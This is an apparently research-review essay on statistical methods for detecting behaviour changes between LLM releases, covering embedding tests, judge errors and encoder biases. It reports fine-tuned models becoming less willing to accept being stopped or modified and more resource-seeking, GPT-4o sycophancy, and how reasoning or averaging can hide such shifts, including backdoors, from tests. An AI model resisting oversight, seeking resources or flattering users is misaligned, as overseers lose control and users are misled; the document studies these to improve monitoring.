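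In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang tested this on the texts that users send to a model. When Yang rearranged the cloud but kept its centre fixed, the best topological measure had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.782 for MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics shifted. Every method had only moderate power against a change of style, which is probably the most relevant of the three changes for tracking versions.

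The advantage of topological summaries over MMD may be due to the choice of bandwidth. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, reduced the variety in sets of embedded news and forum posts, then adjusted them so that their mean and covariance matched those of the originals. With the usual default bandwidth, the median distance between points, MMD had an AUC of 0.60, little better than guessing. At a quarter of that bandwidth or less, its AUC was 1.00. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best topological summary detected 75% of the changes, while a well-tuned MMD detected all of them in about a fifth of the computing time. Another common topological summary detected none. The experiments used human-written texts and artificial changes, so the results may not carry over exactly to model answers. Still, an analyst would do better to try MMD at several bandwidths before turning to topology.

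### When every update is significant

The main objection to the alarm view is that an alarm that goes off at every update is useless. Two releases almost never have exactly the same distribution of answers, so with enough data a test will reject equality every time. In the prompt-by-prompt comparison, collecting a hundred times as many answers per prompt makes it possible to detect a shift one tenth as large. The most sensitive methods can already detect a single step of fine-tuning.

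Sensitivity to geometry can also produce alarms that don't matter in practice. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) measured how small modifications to models changed their internal representations. When accuracy fell by less than 1%, a standard geometric distance called Procrustes triggered an alarm 38.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for a measure based on the rank order of distances.

The reply is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerated amount, rather than whether it is zero. Richter and colleagues' test does this with a tolerance, ε, that reduces the payoff of every bet. With ε = 0.05, a bettor who would otherwise gain 20% per prompt needs 23 prompts instead of 17 to raise an alarm, and one who would otherwise gain only 4% loses money and never raises one. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks and tested whether its toxicity had changed. With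 ε = 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the model's sampling settings, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models. As ε rose towards each model's actual distance from the original, the detection rate fell.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a rougher version of the same idea. Chauvin and his co-authors monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They counted a change only if their statistic rose 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. That left 37 suspected changes, few enough to investigate.

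The ordinary permutation test does not work for testing against a tolerance, because answers from two slightly different versions are not interchangeable. The analyst needs another way to set the threshold. When the test raises no alarm, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) recommends reading the result as "within tolerance" and not as "identical", and even that reading depends on having enough data to detect a change larger than the tolerance. To show that two versions are close, the analyst needs a reversed test, such as those in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). A reversed test starts by assuming that the versions differ by more than the tolerance and looks for evidence against that assumption.

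The harder problem is choosing ε. Richter and colleagues could set it in terms of toxicity, which people already care about. A tolerance of 0.1 in embedding distance has no such meaning. A new layout and a new factual error count the same if they move the answers equally far. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) gives an extreme case for a text kernel, where one provider omitted the space at the start of each answer and this inflated the MMD. So choosing a tolerance again raises the question of whether distance tracks what matters, which the alarm view was meant to avoid.

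Averaging over many prompts can also hide a serious change in one of them. Suppose one prompt out of 100 truly shifts by 0.2, under the same noise as before. In a test of that prompt alone, the squared shift of 0.04 is about three standard deviations. In the average over all 100 prompts, it adds 0.0004, about a third of a standard deviation, and the test will almost certainly miss it. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is also not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only in response to particular inputs.

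When an alarm sounds, the analyst can rank the prompts by how much each contributed to the total and read the answers to the highest-ranked ones. Some prompts will rank highly by chance, so the analyst should collect new answers to all the highest-ranked prompts before concluding that the model's behaviour changed on them.

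## The view that named behaviours should be scored instead

When an embedding test flags a change, somebody still has to read the answers to work out what changed. Some researchers prefer to decide in advance which behaviours matter, such as refusing a dangerous request, and count how often each version shows them. This gives a rate, so the size of a change is easy to understand, such as ten more refusals per hundred requests. Rates can still mislead, as a dispute about GPT-4 showed in 2023.

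### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. They first asked both snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

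Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model's score was simply the share of numbers it called prime, whether or not it had checked them. They gave the same snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes, and that the update had changed how GPT-4 guessed without changing its ability.

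In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. Accuracy on all 1,000 numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always answers "composite" would score 50%, so the June result fits the critique, but the March result is well above chance and doesn't seem to fit.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right (2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4). Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have been able to identify the easy composites but few others.

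The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%, so the lost reasoning probably accounts for much of the fall. Whether this counts as a loss of ability is debatable. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the March version listed the divisors it should try and then didn't try them, whereas Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and thought the logic was mostly sound.

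Chen and colleagues' coding test raised a similar problem, because "writes working code" could refer to two behaviours that moved in opposite directions. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between the March and June versions, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After they removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the time and the March version still passed 52%. The change would be a serious decline for someone who feeds the output straight into other software, but an improvement for someone who copies the code by hand.

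### How Kaplan measures a shift

Chen and colleagues also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on an opinion survey. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between the versions. Repeating the same snapshot is a null run, but they did this for only one task. Kaplan includes null runs in every comparison and calculates the smallest change the test could detect.

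The test covers three behaviours: declining resources or influence that a task doesn't require (self-interest), accepting being stopped or modified (oversight), and refusing harmful requests. Self-interest and oversight each have 30 questions, called stems. A language model rewrote each stem in six ways, giving 180 prompts for each of these two behaviours. Every model version answers every prompt twice, and another language model, the classifier, sorts the answers into categories. On self-interest, an answer can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. The aligned rate is the share of answers that count as aligned.

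Six wordings of the same question tend to get similar answers, so 360 answers are not 360 independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan therefore treats the underlying question, or stem, as the unit. He draws 30 stems at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers to each, and recalculates the difference between the two versions. The spread of 10,000 such results gives the confidence interval. In one comparison, the correlation between paraphrases tripled the variance, so the 360 answers carried about as much information as 120 independent ones.

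To confirm that the test responds to a real change, Kaplan created changes of known strength by further training Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers, called the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Kaplan measured each shift from the 0% version rather than the original model because even training on correct medical advice had side effects, such as cutting Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

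In the null runs, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. However, both samples in a null run came from the same session, so the null runs could not detect differences between sessions. Kaplan got a false alarm when measuring the original Qwen again on a later server, where its aligned rate appeared to have fallen by 2.8 points, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3.

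Kaplan also divided the noise among its sources. Scoring the same answers twice showed that the classifier contributed between 2% and 16% of the variance. The models' own randomness contributed 73% to 96%, and real differences between questions made up the rest. Even when the classifier contributed 16%, making it perfectly repeatable would shrink the standard error by only 8%, whereas doubling the number of stems would shrink it by 29%. But this covers only the classifier's inconsistency, because a mistake it makes every time adds no noise.

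### What a test can detect and what it can rule out

The minimum shift detectable with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would exceed that threshold only half the time. Making the true shift 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance to 80%, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

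With 30 stems, Kaplan could detect a self-interest shift as small as about 3 points in Qwen with its reasoning switched on. The smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Much of the difference comes from the models' baseline rates. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the rate, so it is 0.05 for a model that is aligned 95% of the time and 0.23 for Llama, which was aligned 63% of the time. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many stems, so getting Llama's 10.8 points down to 5 would take about 140.

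Detecting a change in a rare behaviour also takes many answers. Suppose a study reports that harmful answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. The per-answer variances for the two versions add up to about 0.013, so with n answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.013/n). For the difference of 0.005 to equal 2.8 standard errors, n must be about 4,000, even if every answer is independent.

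When the test finds no change, the equivalence bound gives the largest change that could still be hidden. Kaplan reports the end of the 90% confidence interval that is further from zero. The interval is 90% because the analyst tests for a large rise and a large fall separately, each at the 5% level. At the 75% dose with reasoning on, the shift was −1.2 points and the bound was 2.9. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, the shift was −4.7 points and the bound was 9.2. An ordinary report would describe both as "no significant change", although only the first comes close to showing stability.

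Kaplan calculated these bounds and detectable shifts after the experiments, which leaves room to choose a flattering threshold. It is better to fix the bound before collecting the data, as Kaplan did in an earlier study of cheaper ways to run models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which set it at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

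### What the known doses revealed

The table gives the change in Qwen's self-interest score from the 0% version, in percentage points, and the share of new medical questions that got a harmful answer.

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
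| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning off, the score falls steadily as the dose rises, as it should in a working test. With reasoning on, no change is detectable at doses up to 75%, even though the weights are the same. In a separate run at the 75% dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the fall in score from 20.9 points to 4.7.

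So the bound of 2.9 points held only for the setting Kaplan tested. An analyst who ran the 75% version with reasoning on would have declared it stable, and a customer who then switched reasoning off to save money would have got very different behaviour. An embedding model would have the same problem, since it also uses only the answers.

A single overall score can also hide a change. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven behaviours with 47 stems. At the 100% dose, the overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, but the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight. If the other five behaviours had not changed and all seven had counted equally, the overall fall would have been about 5 points. The width of the interval implies that the run could reliably detect only changes of about 7.6 points or more, so the overall score had little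 chance of showing the change.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had shifted in the preliminary run. A behaviour chosen for its large shift usually shows a smaller one when measured again. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems, and with these self-interest fell 12 points at the 100% dose instead of 18.

### Four families over three generations

Kaplan's changes were deliberate. For ordinary releases, the most systematic evidence comes from *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). The paper compares three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety, under three prompt formats. The average absolute change in a test score from one generation to the next was 8.00 percentage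 points.

Noise alone would produce some movement, so Fan and colleagues simulated the average movement without any drift. For each family, test and format, they pooled the three generations to get one rate of correct answers. They drew random scores for all the models at that rate and calculated the average movement in the same way. The simulated average was 2.22 points, and the observed average was 3.6 times as large.

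The simulation treats every answer as an independent draw, including answers to the same question under different formats. But a model that gets a question right under one format is likely to get it right under the others. If it always did, 600 answers would carry no more information than 200, and the simulated average would rise by a factor of √3, to about 3.8, which is still only half the observed movement. Reusing the same questions for every generation, on the other hand, makes real noise smaller than simulated noise. Fan and colleagues recognise both problems and present the ratio as a measure of size, not as a significance test.

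The 2.22 figure comes from a simulation, not a measured null run. The models always chose their most likely next word, so repeating the test on an unchanged model should give almost the same score. The simulation is closer to estimating how much the scores would move if each model had faced different questions.

The audit is good evidence against applying an old score to a new release. Nearly half of the score changes (47.5%) were decreases. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. An embedding distance could not have shown that the second update reversed the gain from the first. However, the models were small (up to 12 billion parameters), and four of the five tests were modified versions of published ones, so their scores may not measure the same thing as the originals.

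### Behaviours that nobody thought to score

A list of named behaviours covers only those that someone thought to include. For example, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, when it released an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

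This objection is fair, but it gives embeddings only limited support. The update was meant to change the answers, so OpenAI already knew that they would change. An embedding alarm would have confirmed this without showing that the change was sycophancy. It could have pointed someone to the prompts whose answers had moved most, as the testers' unease might have done.

Analysts can also score a behaviour after the fact if they keep the old answers. Kaplan had a second judge rate the stored answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Later scoring works only if the prompts gave the behaviour a chance to appear. Answers to factual questions would probably show little about whether a model encourages a user's bad idea.

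### Whether a judge's errors cancel

The other objection is that judges make mistakes. Kaplan's reply, which the algebra only partly supports, is that the test just needs a judge that makes the same mistakes with both versions, because the errors then cancel in the comparison.

Let θ be the true share of answers that show a behaviour. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of those answers that it labels correctly, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of the other answers that it labels correctly. The rate that the judge reports is then

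q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

When the analyst subtracts one version's rate from the other's, the constant 1 − q₀ cancels, leaving a measured shift that is J times the true one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. A true fall from 80% to 70% would then appear as a fall from 78% to 72%.

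Constant errors therefore leave the direction of a change right but make its size too small. Equivalence bounds are also too small. With J at 0.6, a reported bound of 2.9 points would allow a true change of up to 4.8. Kaplan's main classifier probably has a much higher J, since it agreed with reviewers on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. On medical advice, however, it caught only 77% of known harmful answers. If it made no other errors, the true harmful rate would be about 70%, not the 54% in the table.

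The judge's errors are more misleading when they differ between versions. Suppose its sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.8 because the new version phrases things differently. The reported rate falls from 78% to 70%, even though the true rate stays at 80%.

Errors can differ this much in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. For one judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, both judges scored Gemma about 4 points lower.

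Those models come from different companies, and two releases from one company may be easier to compare. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own family, and underrate stronger ones. If the old release was weaker than the judge and the new one is stronger, the scores would then understate the improvement.

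Even when the models stay the same, a change in the kind of answer can keep a scorer's errors from cancelling in a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists and followed up with different prompts. The automatic scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) of 0.916. By its scores, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. The rise was only 2.3 points when a separate language model, used as the reference, rated the same answers, a gap of 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Either could be wrong, since the reference was also a language model, but their disagreement did not cancel between the two follow-ups.

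Both samples in the null run come from the same version, so the judge's error rates are bound to match. Kaplan notes in an earlier study that the expected difference is zero "for any judge, however biased". The null run therefore can't show that errors cancel between versions, though Kaplan cites it as direct evidence that they do. Testing this requires labelling a sample of answers from each version and comparing the judge's error rates. Kaplan's check of the main classifier used 60 answers in all, too few to do this for 40 versions.

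The large effects are reliable. Classifier error could explain the 30-point fall only if it had changed by 30 points between two versions of the same model, and the fall was also large when scored by the second judge, which came from a different developer. The small effects are less reliable. When Kaplan set aside answers that misunderstood the question and took no position, the false alarm between servers shrank from −2.8 to −0.3 points, and the intervals for two other results, which had narrowly excluded zero, now included it.

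If the error rates are known, the analyst can solve for θ by subtracting 1 − q₀ from the reported rate and dividing by J. This is risky when J is small. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in biology, the estimate for one judge moved from −12.7 to −33.0 points, further from the true +4.8. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate to −0.2, but with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Crayton's correction, based on 48 labelled answers per prompt, was also too imprecise to use. Labelling the same prompts for both versions and comparing those labels directly is safer.

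That takes time and money, but it lets the analyst measure how wrong the judge is. People can usually agree on whether an answer refuses a request, but they have no comparable way to establish the correct distance between two answers, so an embedding model's errors are harder to measure.

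## Whether embedding models register the behaviour that matters

Developers train most embedding models with contrastive learning. Each training example contains a question, a passage that answers it and several passages that don't, and training moves the question's vector closer to the answer's and away from the others. Most of the other passages are about something else, so the model can usually pick out the answer by topic alone. A confident answer and a hedged answer to the same question are both relevant to it, so separating them does little to reduce the training loss.

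The human ratings that researchers use to check embedding models have a similar emphasis. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale, which does not mention negation: 0 means that two sentences are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic, and 1 that they are equivalent.

Comparing versions on the same prompts removes most of the variation in topic. The remaining distance between their embeddings combines differences in honesty, hedging and refusal with differences in length, layout and phrasing, and the encoder's training determines how much each one contributes.

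### Negation and factual error

Cao used a tool to negate sentences automatically, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white", and embedded the results with several leading encoders. In 99% of cases, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to a mostly unrelated sentence, which is reasonable because the negation is about the same thing. But in 52% of cases, it was also closer to its negation than to a sentence that people had rated as roughly similar, and in 23% it was closer to its negation than to a near-paraphrase.

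A refusal usually changes far more words than adding "not" does, so encoders may register it better. Hedging is more like Cao's test, because "this is safe" and "this is probably safe" differ by one word.

Factual errors can be just as hard to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured the embedding distance between answers and the documents they should have relied on, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the false answers. When the false answers were taken from other questions, this method caught 96% of them and flagged no correct answers. When they were plausible errors written by ChatGPT, it also flagged every correct answer, which is no better than flagging answers at random. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of the false answers and flagged only 7% of the correct ones. At that catch rate, embeddings would flag about 78% of the correct answers.

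*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar overlap. When language models wrote about named people, their descriptions had an average similarity to a correct one of 0.88 if the model had recognised the person and 0.80 if it hadn't. A made-up biography can still score high because it covers the right subject, such as computer science for a computer scientist.

Both studies try to classify single answers, whereas a version comparison averages many, which can reveal a small difference if there are enough answers. On Sinha's score, which combines embedding similarity with two related measures, false answers averaged 0.332 and correct ones 0.302, with a standard deviation of 0.12 among the correct ones. If a new version's error rate rose from 5% to 10%, its average score would rise by 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 100,000 independent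 answers from each version, compared with about 430 if every answer had an accurate label.

Some results are more favourable to embeddings. In *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026), an embedding-based score ranked a true statement above a corrupted copy of it in 66% to 93% of pairs with a small encoder, depending on the settings, and in nearly all pairs with a larger one. However, the statements were short and built from templates. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) treats disagreement among several answers to the same question as a sign of error. Embedding similarity worked as well for this purpose as models that judge whether one text implies another. This task is closer to version tracking than Sinha's because it compares answers with other answers.

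### Length, position and truncation

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then to longer openings of up to 150 words, and calculated the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. With the BGE encoder, the average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968. With a third encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

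For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between them nearly equals the squared length of their average vector. With BGE, that length went from √0.452 = 0.67 to √0.612 = 0.78, so the average vector moved by at least 0.11. An analyst who represented each version by its average vector would see this as a displacement. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports that vectors crowd together mainly when longer texts mix more subjects, and least when they repeat the same material. The average vector may therefore move less for longer answers to a single question than it did for these comments.

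Even a small change in length can look like a change in content. On Super User, a technical question-and-answer site, the average answer grew from 103 words to 109 after ChatGPT's release. The answers' DeBERTa embeddings also became more similar to one another, by 1.62 standard deviations of the monthly figures. When Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, similarity rose by more, 1.90 standard deviations. They reviewed 31 studies that use embedding similarity in this way, and they list a study of successive model releases among those exposed to the problem.

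Early text also counts for more than late text in an embedding. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) groups search questions by where in a passage the answer begins. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, search quality was 85.2 out of 100 when the answer began in the first 100 characters, but 71.1 when it began after the first 500. Keyword search scored between 77 and 81 wherever the answer began, so the later answers weren't simply harder to find. One encoder, NV-embed-v2, lost only about two points. The passages averaged 117 words, so the effect doesn't require long documents.

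Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied their order. The document's vector was closest to whichever article came first. The vectors may therefore shift when a new model version moves its safety warning from the first sentence to the last, even though the content is the same. They may hardly move if the new version drops a warning that used to come last.

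Text beyond an encoder's input limit has no effect on the embedding. In the Reddit study that Liu and Shu re-examined, the main analysis cut every comment at 256 tokens, roughly 190 words, and a follow-up analysis used 128. At 256 tokens, a 500-word answer that ends with a warning has the same vector as the same answer without the warning. A version that doubles its answers from 300 words to 600 could also appear unchanged. Some newer encoders accept 8,192 tokens, including both that Schuhmacher and colleagues tested, but early text still dominated the embeddings from those two.

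### Style and authorship

Style affects embeddings too, though apparently less than topic does. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) used Raymond Queneau's 73 retellings of one bus journey, each in a different style, and 73 short news items by Félix Fénéon, which cover many topics in a single style. They had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's many styles, so the four sets of texts covered every combination of fixed or varied topic and fixed or varied style. Varying the style spread the vectors out, and varying the topic spread them out more. This comparison is rough, because they measured the spread after a UMAP projection. Results also varied widely by encoder. When the researchers sorted the English texts into four groups using a two-dimensional PCA of the embeddings, the match with the true groups ranged from 0.47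 to 0.78 across twelve encoders, where 1 is perfect.

Some encoders also rank text written by language models above text written by people. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 encoders on human-written and model-written passages with the same meaning. The five encoders trained on labels showing which passages were relevant to a query ranked the model-written passages higher on all 14 datasets. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed. To test whether the labels caused the bias, Huang and colleagues took Contriever, an encoder trained without such labels, and trained it on one labelled dataset. Its preference for human text on that dataset fell from 0.280 to 0.012, on a scale from −1 to 1.

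The difference between the embeddings of model-written and human-written text also pointed in a similar direction across datasets. Model-written passages tend to be more predictable, which is one aspect of fluency. The embeddings of a release with smoother prose might therefore shift in this direction even if what the model will or won't say hasn't changed.

### The shared average direction and the limits of cosine

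Random pairs of comments in Liu and Shu's Reddit data have an average cosine of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. The high values reflect the common direction mentioned earlier, the direction of the average vector. With DeBERTa, the average vector has a length of √0.924 = 0.96, almost as long as the individual vectors, so differences in meaning can change the cosine only slightly. A cosine of 0.9 is below the average for random pairs with DeBERTa but would be unusually high with mpnet.

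Centring, which means subtracting the average vector from every text's vector, brings the cosines of unrelated texts to around zero. It doesn't change straight-line distances, just as adding (20, 20) didn't in the earlier example. It also doesn't remove the effect of length. After centring, DeBERTa's average cosine was 0.337 for 10-word comments, 0.026 at 40 words and 0.321 at 150.

Analysts often stretch the centred vectors back to length 1, which can reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu re-examined an experiment in which writers who had seen an AI-generated idea produced stories more similar to one another than other writers did. The finding held with all three encoders, but centring and stretching reversed it in every case. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so centring left them with short vectors, and stretching those vectors magnified the small differences between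 them. The overall average also depends on which texts go into it, so adding a new release can change every centred cosine among the older releases.

Cosines can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for linear matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Dividing every item's second coordinate by 3 and multiplying every user's by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the two items' vectors become (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3), which have a cosine of 0.8.

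The proof applies when training penalises only the size of the product of the user vectors and item vectors. When training penalises the two sets separately, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks, which include text encoders, but their proof covers only linear models. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for many text encoders. Rescaling the vectors after training doesn't remove the ambiguity. This is a good defence of cosine as a well-defined quantity, but it can still be insensitive to hedging.

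### Whether a fixed encoder's bias cancels

When the same encoder processes both versions, a constant offset cancels in the comparison, as a judge's constant errors do, but a bias that depends on the answers does not, because the new version may write different kinds of answers.

Suppose an encoder represents hedging with its first coordinate and length with its second, and adds the same offset to every vector. BGE's shift of 0.11 between 10 and 150 words, which is 3.9 doublings, makes about 0.03 per doubling a plausible size for the length effect. If the old version writes 40 words and the new one 160, length alone moves the average by 0.06. Suppose also that a real loss of hedging would move it by 0.02.

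| What changed | Displacement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Less hedging only | (−0.02, 0) | 0.020 |
| Longer answers only | (0, 0.06) | 0.060 |
| Both | (−0.02, 0.06) | 0.063 |

The offset no longer affects any row, but the length effect remains. When the answers are already longer, the loss of hedging adds only 0.003 to the distance. If the typical null-run distance were 0.03, an analyst would probably notice the longer answers but miss the loss of hedging on its own.

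Longer answers are a real change in behaviour that the encoder should register, but reporting the distance as a change in hedging would be a mistake. Comparing answers of similar length reduces the problem, but it may also hide some of the change in hedging, because caveats add length.

### What a second encoder adds

An obvious check is to repeat the analysis with a different encoder. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, show how much results can depend on the encoder. They collected at least five years of writing by each of 412 people. For every document, they had language models write another of the same length on the same topic. They then averaged each author's vectors by year and added up the distances between successive years.

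The human writing drifted more than the model's in 78% to 80% of matched pairs when measured with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and in about 68% with a larger encoder, E5-Large. With vectors of word frequencies compressed to ten numbers, the human writing drifted more in only 22% to 26% of pairs, so the models seemed to drift more than the people.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the meaning of people's writing changes over the years, while models mostly vary their wording. That may be right, but the models themselves never changed, and in the main comparison they wrote each document independently, so all of their apparent drift came from the changing prompts and from chance. This drift looked larger than the human drift with some types of vector and smaller with others.

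Because MiniLM and E5-Large agree, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one encoder. Their agreement is weaker evidence against problems that both share, since both were trained to put related texts close together. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. They reworded prompts without changing their meaning and measured how much each model's answers moved. Three encoders from the Sentence-BERT family ranked the models consistently, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that they had measured a real property of the models.

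Such agreement is weaker evidence when the encoders make similar errors. If the errors of any two encoders have a correlation of ρ, averaging K encoders reduces the error only as much as averaging K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, three encoders are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones. Encoders can also agree on a wrong answer when the analyst makes the same mistake with each of them, as happened with the centred and stretched stories.

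Agreement between methods is more persuasive when they have different weaknesses, as a sentence encoder and word frequencies do. Disagreement can be useful too. If BGE shows a large shift and mpnet shows almost none, the analyst should first check whether the answers became longer.

### Encoders tuned to a trait

Another option is to make an encoder more sensitive to the trait of interest. In the negation study, Cao measured how much each of an encoder's dimensions helped place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Giving the most helpful dimensions exponentially more weight improved the encoder's handling of negation without retraining it. The same method might work for hedging, given enough examples that each contain an answer, a paraphrase of it and a copy with the caveats removed.

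This is close to scoring a named behaviour, because someone has to decide that hedging matters and prepare the examples. Its advantage is that the analyst can apply new weights to saved vectors.

Interpretable features could help when nobody knows in advance which trait will change. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features out of a large set. People can label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. For example, an analyst could then describe a displacement as fewer caveats and more bullet points. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) similarly use independent component analysis to look for axes that vary independently of one another. They split the cosine between two texts into a contribution from each axis, so a reader can see which shared meanings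 make the texts similar.

The labels still need checking against human-scored answers. These methods also can't recover a distinction that the encoder has lost, so a hedged answer and a confident one with the same vector will have the same features.

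## Whether a measured shift comes from the model

Even an encoder that registered every relevant difference could not show why the answers had changed. Retraining a model changes its answers, but so can new serving software, an instruction that the company adds to each request, or an edit to the researchers' own code. These causes are hard to tell apart. In their study of the 2024 US election, Cen and colleagues found three abrupt changes and could explain only one.

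### Three jumps during an election

The study ran from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Its survey combined 573 questions with 21 variations, such as adding "I am a Democrat", to make over 12,000 prompts. Some questions, such as when the election would take place, should have had the same answer throughout. Others, such as who would win, could depend on the news. Four of the twelve models could search the web. The other eight couldn't retrieve news, so a lasting change in their answers must have had some other cause.

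Among the models without web access, cosine distance from each model's average answer over the whole period jumped on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump appeared only in GPT-4o and is explained by OpenAI's switch to newer weights. Cen and colleagues found no clear reason for the other two.

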